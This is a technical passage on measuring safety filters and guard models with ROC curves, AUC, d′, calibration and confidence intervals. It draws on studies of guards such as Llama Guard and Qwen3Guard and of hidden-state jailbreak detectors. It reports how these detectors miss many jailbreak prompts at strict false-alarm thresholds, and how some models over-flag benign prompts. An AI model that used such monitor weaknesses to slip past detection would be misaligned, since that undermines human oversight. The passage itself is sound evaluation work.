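Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function g, one that always gives a higher output for a higher input, changes the probabilities but keeps the items in the same order. An item scores at or above a threshold t exactly when its rescaled score is at or above g(t), so every old threshold has a new one that flags the same items, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. The ROC curve and the AUC therefore stay the same. This means a moderation service's scores can be used to draw an ROC curve even if they aren't probabilities.

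Temperature scaling doesn't change a two-option score of 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold stay the same. Any other threshold has to be adjusted to keep the same verdicts. If a developer flags items at 0.9 and then applies T = 3 without adjusting the threshold, the filter will flag only items that used to score at least 0.9986. The developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.675.

With three or more options, changing the temperature T can change how items rank by their probability of "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, for example, can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Suppose the logits for "unsafe", "safe" and "controversial" are 2, 1 and −10 for one item, and 2, 0 and 0 for another. The first item has a lower probability of "unsafe" than the second at T = 1 (73% against 79%) but a higher probability at T = 5 (52% against 43%).

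Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which divides a guard's probabilities by the ones it gives to a meaningless input such as a space. For a two-option score, this also preserves the ranking of prompts, but it changes which original score becomes 0.5. Llama Guard 2 gives a space a 1.1% probability of being unsafe, so after the correction it flags every prompt that originally scored at least 1.1%. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell from 22.9% to 20.0%.

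WildGuard's results show the risk of judging such a correction by ECE alone. After the correction, WildGuard flags anything it originally scored above about 0.5%, so it flags far more. Its ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which includes benign prompts. Temperature scaling was more useful for responses, but Liu and colleagues found no method that worked for every guard.

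Calibration has since improved in some guards. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%, and Hu found that the same method cut the calibration error of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports better calibration from training a guard to score paraphrases consistently. *UniGuard* (2026) penalizes overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence during training. But *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard ranks items well yet makes many errors with more than 90% confidence.

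Sampling temperature is a different setting with a similar name. It also divides the logits by a constant, but it does so while the model is generating its answer, so it can change the verdict. A guard that samples its answer from these probabilities would flag item C in 73% of runs at a sampling temperature of 1 and in 58% at 3. For item D, which it should rarely flag, the rate would rise from 12% to 34%. The higher temperature brings the two rates closer together, so the verdicts separate harmful items from benign ones less well, even though the underlying log-odds are the same.

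### Models that predict their own refusals

A tester can also get a rating from a refusing model by asking it to predict whether it would refuse and to rate its confidence. Gondil tried this with four models, using 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, each in three wordings. Each model first made its prediction and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and an automated classifier recorded whether it refused.

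A hit here is a refusal that the model predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen. The resulting d′ measures how well the model predicts its own refusals, not how well it recognizes harm. A model that refused every question about gardening, and always predicted that it would, could have a very high d′.

| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions | ECE | Share at confidence 5 | Correct at confidence 5 |
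|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 65.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 | 79.1% | 76.3% |

All four models predicted their refusals fairly well, but they leaned toward different kinds of error. Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and failed to predict one only 3 times. Its error rate was highest for requests that Gondil had classed as "likely harmful" (20.7%), compared with 9.0% for "borderline" requests. Borderline requests were easy to predict because the models almost never refused them, whereas they refused 57% of the likely harmful ones. Questions about weapons were the hardest to predict overall.

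Llama's d′ and c are not quite consistent with its accuracy figures. A d′ of 3.29 and a c of −0.86 imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, but the model wrongly predicted a refusal for about 31% of the requests it consistently answered. Combining the 31% rate with its 98.9% accuracy on requests it consistently refused would give a d′ of about 2.8.

All four models chose 5 for most of their predictions, so the confidence ratings add less information than a five-point scale could. Reviewing only the less confident predictions would work well for Sonnet 4.5 but would do little for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at confidence 5. Llama was less accurate at confidence 5 than overall.

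Predictions were also less reliable for requests that a model refused only some of the time, where d′ fell to between 0.5 and 2.1. Each request was tested with one reply to each of three wordings, so its refusal rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This could explain why almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil takes as a sign that models rarely switch between refusing and complying.

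## Drawing the ROC curve and summarising it

Once a tester has graded scores, they can draw the ROC curve. The made-up example below goes from raw ratings to the figures testers use to summarise the curve.

### From ratings to a curve

Suppose a filter, X, grades 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from 1 (surely harmless) to 5 (surely harmful). To find one operating point, the tester chooses a grade, treats every prompt at or above it as flagged, and calculates the fraction flagged in each group. Repeating this for each grade gives the whole curve.

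| Grade | Harmful items | Benign items | Hit rate if flagging from this grade up | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4 | 50% | 2% | 0.00 | −2.05 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 70% | 10% | 0.52 | −1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 85% | 25% | 1.04 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% | – | – |

Five grades give four informative points, because flagging from grade 1 up means flagging everything. The simplest curve joins the points with straight lines, starting at the lower left corner and ending at the upper right. The region under each line is a trapezoid, and its area is the step in the false-alarm rate times the average of the hit rates at its two ends. From left to right, the five areas are 0.005, 0.048, 0.116, 0.225 and 0.488, which add up to an AUC of 0.882.

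Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 40,000 ways to pair a harmful item with a benign one. The harmful item has the higher grade in 33,300 of them, and the two tie in 3,940. Counting each tie as half gives 35,270 out of 40,000, or 0.882.

Because of the ties, this AUC depends on how fine the scale is. If the tester had recorded only whether each item scored at least 4, the same filter would have a curve with a single point between its corners and an AUC of 0.80. A trapezoid AUC from a five-point rating therefore tends to be lower than one from a continuous score for the same filter.

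### Fitting a smooth curve

If the underlying scores of both groups follow normal distributions, the points fall on a straight line once both rates are converted with the z function:

z(H) = a + s × z(F)

An ordinary least-squares line fitted to the four points has slope s = 0.80 and intercept a = 1.61. It predicts hit rates of 48%, 72%, 86% and 95%, close to the actual 50%, 70%, 85% and 95%.

Landy warns against ordinary regression for real data because it treats the horizontal values as exact, but here both rates are measurements. The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the thresholds and score distributions that make the observed counts most probable. The regression line is close enough to show the method.

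The slope is the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the harmful scores. Moving the threshold by one benign standard deviation changes z(F) by 1. If z(H) changes by only 0.80, that distance is 0.80 of a harmful standard deviation, so the harmful scores are about 1.25 times as spread out. This could happen if the harmful set mixes blatant requests with subtle ones. Testers have to measure the slope for each language model because it may not be 1.

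When the slope isn't 1, d′ depends on the threshold. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) in the table gives a d′ of 2.05 at the strictest threshold, then 1.81, 1.71 and 1.64 as the threshold falls. Someone who saw only the first and last points might conclude that the filter had become worse at recognizing harm.

A measure called d_a avoids this by using the whole line:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × a

d_a is the distance between the means of the two distributions divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. For Filter X, the means are 2.00 benign standard deviations apart, or 1.61 harmful ones, and d_a is 1.103 × 1.606 = 1.77. When the two standard deviations are equal, d_a equals d′.

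The area under the fitted curve is Φ(d_a/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a number of standard deviations back into a proportion. The area is 0.895, compared with 0.882 for the trapezoids, because the fitted curve bows above the straight lines between the points. With a finer scale, many of the tied pairs would separate, mostly with the harmful item scored higher, and the trapezoid area would move closer to the fitted one. But the fitted area depends on the assumption that the distributions are normal, which the trapezoids don't need.

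Landy points out that if the two distributions have unequal spreads, they cross twice, so an extremely low score can be better evidence for the more variable group than for the other. For Filter X, the second crossing is about eight standard deviations below the benign mean, where no prompt is likely to score. The second crossing would matter more if the spreads were very different.

### Two filters whose curves cross

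Now suppose a second filter, Y, rates the same prompts. It gives the benign ones the same grades as X does, but its counts of harmful prompts at grades 5 down to 1 are 70, 80, 36, 12 and 2. Compared with X, Y gives fewer harmful prompts the top grade but leaves fewer at the bottom of the scale.

| | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (trapezoids) | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| d_a | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| z-ROC slope | 0.80 | 1.32 |
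| Average hit rate for false-alarm rates up to 10% | 53.0% | 47.5% |
| Hit rate at 2% false alarms | 50% | 35% |
| Hit rate at 10% false alarms | 70% | 75% |
| Average precision, half of items harmful | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| Average precision, 1% of items harmful | 0.121 | 0.089 |

Y has the higher AUC and d_a, but the curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 8%, and below that rate X catches more harmful prompts. A developer who can't accept more than 2% false alarms should choose X, which catches 100 of the 200 harmful prompts while Y catches 70. Choosing by AUC would be a mistake here because most of Y's advantage lies at false-alarm rates the developer would never use.

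ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, explains that developers usually compare similar classifiers, often successive versions of one system, whose curves are unlikely to stay apart over their whole length. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

One remedy is the partial area, which includes only the part of the curve at low false-alarm rates. Up to a rate of 10%, X has an area of 0.053 and Y has 0.0475. Dividing each area by the width of that region, 0.10, gives the average hit rates in the table. The tester still has to choose the highest false-alarm rate to include. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) uses a partial area because even a 10% false-alarm rate may be too high when harmful items are rare.

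The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to interpret if the scale is fine enough. Filter X has no threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It could reach that rate by flagging a random half of its grade 5 items, for a hit rate of 25%. The fitted curve suggests that a finer scale could give a hit rate of 40% at the same false-alarm rate, but that figure is extrapolated beyond the data.

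### Precision and prevalence

Average precision summarises a different graph, the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the hit rate, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful:

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Here π is the prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Each figure in the table above is the sum, over all thresholds, of the precision at that threshold multiplied by the increase in hit rate since the previous one.

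If Filter X flags only grade 5 items, its precision is 96% on a test set that is half harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision is 20%, so four out of five flagged prompts are benign, even though the hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same. The same drop in prevalence lowers X's average precision across all thresholds from 0.862 to 0.121, while its AUC stays at 0.882.

The baseline changes too, because a classifier that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes. An average precision of 0.121 is therefore poor for a balanced test but about twelve times the chance level when 1% of items are harmful. Its simulation of a low-prevalence case includes a classifier with an AUC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32. The two figures are consistent, because the AUC describes how well the classifier ranks items, while the average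 precision reflects how many false alarms come with its hits.

Precision matters to the people who handle flagged items, but average precision is a poor way to compare filters tested on data with different proportions of harmful items. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* warns that even the ranking of two filters can depend on this proportion. In the example, Y has the higher average precision when half the items are harmful, but X does when 1% are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this dependence is undesirable in a general comparison of models, although precision-recall curves may suit the aims of a particular deployment.

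*Resolving power* (2023) explains when the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve can rank two filters differently. If one filter's ROC curve is never below the other's, both areas rank the filters the same way. If the ROC curves cross, the rankings can differ, and the precision-recall area then favors the filter that does better at low false-alarm rates. This makes the precision-recall area attractive when harmful items are rare, but small test sets with few harmful items give an imprecise estimate of the precision-recall curve.

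A tester who knows the likely prevalence can get most of this information more directly by calculating precision from that prevalence and the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the intended threshold. If the prevalence estimate changes, the tester can quickly redo this calculation, but can't convert a published average precision to the new prevalence without the underlying curve.

### Hand's objection to AUC

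Hand's main criticism is that AUC is incoherent as a measure of how well a classifier will perform in use, because it weights errors differently for different classifiers. This would apply even if ROC curves never crossed.

If a developer knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, they can choose the threshold that minimises the total harm from errors. Usually the developer doesn't know this exactly, so a reasonable approach is to consider a range of harm ratios, find the lowest total harm for each, and take a weighted average. Hand shows that AUC amounts to such an average, but with weights that come from the classifier's own scores.

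Flagging filter X's grade 1 items would catch 10 more harmful prompts and wrongly flag 100 more benign ones, so it breaks even if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. For filter Y, the same step would catch 2 more harmful prompts and wrongly flag 100 more benign ones, so it breaks even at a ratio of 50. In Hand's average, the weight on each ratio is the share of all items with that grade. AUC therefore puts 27.5% of its weight on a ratio of 10 for X and 25.5% on a ratio of 50 for Y, even though the harm from a missed prompt doesn't depend on which filter missed it.

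Hand instead proposed the H measure, which uses the same weights on cost ratios for every classifier. Ideally, someone who knows the application would choose the weights, but he also provides a default for when nobody can specify them.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept his mathematics but dispute his assumption that whoever uses the classifier will find the best threshold for each cost ratio. They consider this too optimistic, since many users don't know how to find that threshold, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on another.

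They suppose instead that the user picks an item at random and takes its score as the threshold, with every balance between the two kinds of error equally likely. The expected loss on a scale from 0 to 1 is then:

(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

A higher AUC always means a lower expected loss, and the weighting no longer depends on the classifier. Filter X has an expected loss of 0.309. Even a perfect classifier has an expected loss of 0.25, because many randomly chosen thresholds are bad.

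Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve. The cost curve plots the lowest achievable loss against the balance of costs. Flach and colleagues argue that Hand's default weights are no less arbitrary than treating all balances as equally likely. The H measure also depends on prevalence, which Hand considers necessary but Flach and colleagues do not.

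Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) later argued that the problem doesn't depend on costs. They convert each classifier's scores to probabilities and average the share of items it classifies correctly over a range of thresholds. AUC is equivalent to such an average, but the range again depends on the classifier's scores. In their view, how likely someone is to use a threshold of 0.9 shouldn't depend on which classifier produced the probabilities.

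Hand and Anagnostopoulos allow an exception for screening, where staff can examine only a fixed share of items. Whether a prompt gets flagged then depends on how many others score higher, so different classifiers can reasonably use different thresholds. AUC is coherent in this case, but it treats every share as equally likely, including flagging nearly everything. They think this assumption is seldom if ever realistic. If the share is known, the tester can measure performance at that share.

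Neither side disputes the interpretation of AUC as a ranking probability, which Flach and colleagues explicitly call coherent. AUC is therefore a reasonable measure of discriminability, which is how signal detection theory uses it. The dispute is about using AUC to predict losses. The random threshold in Flach and colleagues' reply is a weak point here, because developers of safety filters normally choose thresholds to meet a limit on false alarms. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended choosing a measure to match the way the threshold will be set. For a filter with a fixed limit on false alarms, the natural measure is its hit rate at that limit.

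### High AUC, few hits

The gap between AUC and performance at a strict threshold can be very large. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured it for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal computations:

- MTK compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. It records how the two kinds are interleaved among the prompt's nearest neighbors, then scores how unusual the pattern is.
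- GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given reply more likely. It compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signals related to refusal in the hidden states of the model's layers.
- A linear probe classifies hidden states after training on MTK's reference prompts.

The comparison also included a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. This detector uses only the wording and can pick out strange strings of characters.

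Tehabsim and colleagues ran each detector with four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on twelve families of jailbreak prompts. They set thresholds to flag 1% or 5% of a sample of benign prompts from real users, because thresholds set on curated instructions produced far more false alarms on real traffic. They then measured the false-alarm rate on 500 other prompts. The table gives averages over the twelve families for two of the models.

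| Model | Detector | AUC | Hit rate at 1% target | Hit rate at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama 2 | Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 | Perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 | MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 | Perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

On Llama 3, MTK had a higher AUC than the probe and caught more jailbreaks at the 5% false-alarm target. But at the 1% target, the probe caught 41.6% of jailbreaks, more than twice as many as MTK, and its measured false-alarm rate was slightly lower (0.4% compared with 0.6%). This was the highest catch rate of any of the four internal detectors on any model at the 1% target.

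On Llama 2, the perplexity detector had an AUC of 0.574, barely better than guessing, yet it caught more jailbreaks at the 1% target than MTK, which had an AUC of 0.935. It caught every prompt in one family, which alone adds 8.3 percentage points to its average detection rate over twelve families, but did much worse on jailbreaks written in fluent language. A detector that is excellent on a few families can have the same average AUC as one that is mediocre on all of them.

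A high AUC for a single family can go with a low hit rate. For one family on Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, that AUC would imply a hit rate of about 73%. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, MTK caught all of the prompts. Most of the family's scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold, higher than most benign scores but lower than the top few percent.

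Lowering the threshold slightly would fix that case, if the developer could accept the extra false alarms. It wouldn't help much with HiddenDetect on Llama 3, where the detector's AUC for the same family was 0.090. HiddenDetect usually scored these jailbreaks lower than benign prompts, so the developer would need a different score. Tehabsim and colleagues call the first problem an operating-point failure and the second a ranking failure. Reporting both the AUC and the hit rate for each family shows which problem a detector has.

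Such gaps were common. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts in which the AUC was at least 0.85 but the hit rate was below 20%.

These results don't establish which detector is best. Some of the versions tested were adaptations of the originals, and the averages weight the families equally although one has only 19 prompts. The attackers used published prompts without adapting them to the detectors. A hit means a detector flagged a jailbreak prompt, whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer.

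The sample of benign prompts is also small for such a strict target. With 500 prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1% is only five false alarms, and the difference between 0.4% and 0.6% is a single prompt. But chance differences of this size can't explain why the hit rate is 17.4% when the AUC is 0.962.

### How certain the summary is

Every point on an ROC curve is an estimate from a limited number of items. Filter X flagged 4 of 200 benign prompts at its strictest threshold, for a false-alarm rate of 2%. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%. The hit rate of 50% has an interval of 43% to 57%. The false-alarm rate is much less certain in relative terms, since it could be as low as a quarter of the measured value or as high as two and a half times that value.

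AUC uses all the items, so it is usually more precise. Its standard error depends on how much the individual items vary. For each harmful item, the tester calculates the share of benign items it outranks, with ties counting as half, and for each benign item the share of harmful items that outrank it. The variance of the AUC is then:

Var(AUC) = S²_harmful / m + S²_benign / n

S² is the variance of those shares within each group, and m and n are the numbers of harmful and benign items. For X, the standard error is 0.016, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.91.

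DeLong's test uses the same calculation to compare two AUCs, and it accounts for pairing. When two filters score the same prompts, the same ones tend to be difficult for both, so some of the chance variation cancels out. Y's AUC is 0.029 higher than X's. If the filters had been tested on separate sets of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −0.013 to 0.072, which includes zero. If they scored the same prompts and the sampling errors in their AUCs had a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 0.002 to 0.056. The test requires both filters' scores for each item, which is a good reason to publish them.

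DeLong's test compares the whole area under each curve, so it can't show which filter is better at a 2% false-alarm rate. It also assumes the items are independent, and test prompts often aren't. For instance, a filter that wrongly flags one of OR-Bench's five rewrites of a harmful request may well flag the others.

The bootstrap can handle both problems. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the hit rate or AUC. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. If prompts come in families, the tester draws whole families instead of single prompts. If the threshold was chosen using the test data, the tester has to set it again in each new sample, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the threshold.

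*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) used this method to evaluate a classifier that screens protein sequences for signs of toxicity. The test set had 482 harmless stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences, in 444 clusters of similar sequences. With 362 benign sequences, the false-alarm rate can change only in steps of 0.276 percentage points, so no threshold gives exactly 1%. The closest threshold flagged four benign sequences, a rate of 1.105%.

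At that threshold, the classifier had a hit rate of 72%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 89%. The interval is so wide because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring benign sequences, which change from one bootstrap sample to the next. A variant of the classifier had an AUC of 0.985, with a narrow interval from 0.973 to 0.993, but its hit rate at the same false-alarm rate was 53.9%, with an interval from 2% to 91%. The test showed that the variant ranked sequences well but gave almost no information about how many toxins it would catch at a strict threshold.

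A result of no false alarms also needs an interval, and here the bootstrap fails. If the filter flagged no benign items in the original sample, it flags none in any new sample either, so the interval runs from zero to zero. An exact calculation gives a sensible answer. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided upper limit:

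p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A filter that raises no false alarms on 300 benign items could therefore still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 benign items with no false alarms.

This limit also depends on the items being independent. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues found that their complete screening system refused none of 288 legitimate gene-editing plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03%. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the gene's name. Counting the three templates as the independent items raises the limit to 63.2%. The team published both figures and did not claim that either guarantees performance in use.

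Most test sets fall between these extremes. If prompts come in families of k, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent items is roughly n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]. So 300 benign prompts in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to roughly 100 independent prompts. If none of them caused a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 3%, rather than the 1% for 300 independent prompts.

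How useful a test is often depends on the number of benign items. Measuring a hit rate of 70% to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 harmful items, if the items are independent. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 benign items, and to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500.

Resampling the test prompts does not capture variation in the filter itself. MTK's scores depend on which reference prompts it uses. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts, the hit rate for one jailbreak family on the Mistral model ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran MTK with 50 random seeds, each of which selects different reference and test prompts. The seed in MTK's published settings ranked first for average AUC on three of the four models and second on the other. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers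 chose seeds. Because a single published run can be unrepresentative, a tester should repeat the evaluation with several reference sets and report the range.

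## When only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate are known

Few published results include an ROC curve. A system card, the document a developer releases with a new model, usually gives one refusal rate for harmful prompts and one for benign prompts. An outsider testing a closed interface gets the same two kinds of rate. Calculating d′ and c from them requires an assumption about how widely the scores for harmful and benign prompts are spread.

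### From counts to d′ and c

The calculation should start from counts, because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z value. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (harmful items + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (benign items + 1)

Gondil and Gupta and Tanwisuth both use it. A tester should apply it to every system in a comparison, not only to those with extreme rates.

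Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 harmful prompts and 10 of 250 benign ones. The corrected rates are 89.8% and 4.2%, which give a d′ of 3.00 and a c of 0.23. The standard errors follow from the binomial variance of each rate:

SE(d′)² = H(1 − H) / [m × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n × φ(z(F))²]

SE(c) = SE(d′) / 2

Here m and n are the numbers of harmful and benign items, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point. In the example, SE(d′) is 0.19, so the 95% interval for d′ runs from about 2.6 to 3.4. If the prompts come in families of similar items, the true interval is wider.

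In very small tests, the correction largely determines d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. A model that made no mistakes on 15 harmful and 15 benign requests would get a d′ of 3.73, while one that made none on 200 of each would get 5.62. Both figures reflect the size of the test rather than how good the model is. A model with a d′ of 2.62 (a hit rate of 90.5% and a false-alarm rate of 9.5%) would get a perfect score on the 30 requests one time in 20.

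Rounding causes a similar problem in system cards. A hit rate given as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, and d′ differs by 0.4 between those two values from this rounding alone.

### Safety-Flag

Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark because accuracy doesn't show whether a moderator's errors are mostly false alarms on benign content or mostly misses on harmful content. The benchmark contains about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and every model answers the same question about each item, whether to flag it or not. As a check, two language models relabeled 150 items. Their chance-corrected agreement with the benchmark's labels was 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

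The table gives Hu's results for eight general-purpose models, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates. With about 700 items of each kind, the standard error is 0.08 to 0.09 for most values of d′ and half that for c.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.3% | 18.6% | 86.4% | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.6% | 9.7% | 85.6% | 2.16 | 0.22 |
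| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.1% | 5.7% | 84.7% | 2.26 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 27.2% | 82.7% | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9% | 15.1% | 79.5% | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 40.3% | 74.5% | 1.52 | −0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 9.8% | 67.8% | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 84.8% | 53.6% | 0.40 | −1.23 |

GPT-5.4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini, but its d′ is slightly lower. The difference in d′ is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.13, too uncertain to show which model separates the two classes better. Both models judged the same items, which probably makes the true standard error smaller, but their sampling errors would need a correlation of about 0.85 for the difference to be significant. The difference in c is much clearer, at 0.23 with a standard error of 0.06. GPT-4.1-mini has a higher threshold for flagging, far enough from the midpoint to lower its accuracy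 on a balanced test. At the midpoint, a d′ of 2.26 would give 87.1% correct.

Llama-3.1-8B separates the two classes poorly and flags almost everything. But swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" raises its d′ on the XSTest items from 0.8 to about 2.2, and rewording the instruction raises it by nearly as much. The low d′ therefore describes the model with one particular prompt, not its general ability to separate the classes.

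Hu also tested four dedicated guards on six benchmarks, leaving out one about everyday morality that they weren't built for. All four had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average, but this needn't mean better separation. On these six benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 has a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and Gemma-2-9B has 27.5%, yet their d′ values are 2.06 and 2.03. They differ in c, which is 0.63 for Llama Guard 3 and −0.42 for Gemma. WildGuard has the highest d′ of the four guards, at 2.35, though its training data overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

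### Averages and mixed test sets

The rates in the table are averages over seven benchmarks, and they vary widely from one benchmark to another. OLMo-2-7B flagged 84% of harmful and 9% of benign items from XSTest, which gives a d′ of 2.3. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts paired with responses, it flagged 6% of harmful items and 7% of benign ones, so it couldn't tell them apart.

Averaging the rates across benchmarks also tends to lower d′ if a model flags more readily on some benchmarks than on others, because a point halfway between two points on a bowed ROC curve lies below the curve. Calculating d′ for each benchmark and then averaging gives 1.84 for Mistral-7B and 1.88 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller gap than between the 1.52 and 1.67 in the table. Averaging the rates lowered Mistral's d′ more because its false-alarm rate ranged from 22% to 65%.

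The criterion c is even harder to compare between tests, because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the average benign and harmful scores, which depends on the test items. If a filter's threshold is 1, and benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, then c is 0. If a tester replaces the benign items with lookalikes that average 1, the midpoint rises to 1.5 and c becomes −0.5. The filter now seems more prone to flag, although its threshold has not changed.

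In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to give all models a common zero point. Their test, FlipAct, gives a model a situation, such as a very dry room, and the model answers whether using a certain tool would be wise. A fixed rule scores how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room, from −3 to 3, and the right answer is "yes" for any score above 0. The criterion is the score at which a curve fitted to the model's answers crosses 50% "yes".

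Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criterion (c) values of 2.18 and −1.10, meaning that one was reluctant to act and the other too ready. A bias toward the word "no" can account for part of such a value. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "no" meant acting, they found that this bias explained nearly all of the apparent caution in four of 16 models. Even on a common scale, a model's c on FlipAct didn't consistently predict its c on other benchmarks.

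### One point doesn't fix the curve

When harmful and benign scores aren't equally spread, d′ changes with the threshold. For Filter X, it fell from 2.05 to 1.64.

Qwen3Guard, a real guard, shows the same drift. It can be measured at two thresholds because it has a middle label, "controversial". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested it and 13 other guards on 79,331 texts. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's published precision and recall figures.

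| "Controversial" counts as | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.8% | 6.9% | 1.40 | 0.78 |
| Unsafe | 84.0% | 46.1% | 1.09 | −0.45 |

With so many texts, the drop in d′ can't be chance, and the guard's answers are the same in both rows. The z-ROC line through the two points has a slope of 0.78, close to Filter X's 0.80. One row alone isn't enough to calculate the slope.

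There is little evidence on slopes from other systems. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports slopes between about 0.5 and 0.9 for three small language models, and gives about 0.8 as typical of human recognition memory. But those models were answering factual questions, and the score was the probability they gave their own answers, so the figures may not apply to refusals. Slopes can also exceed 1. The two ways of counting partial refusals on XSTest, described earlier, imply a slope of about 1.6 for Mistral's model, though with so few prompts the true slope could be from roughly 0.7 to 2.5.

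A tester can therefore calculate d_a for several slopes and report the range:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The table applies this to four of the Safety-Flag models.

| Model | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.91 | 2.10 | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.86 | 2.14 | 2.26 | 2.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
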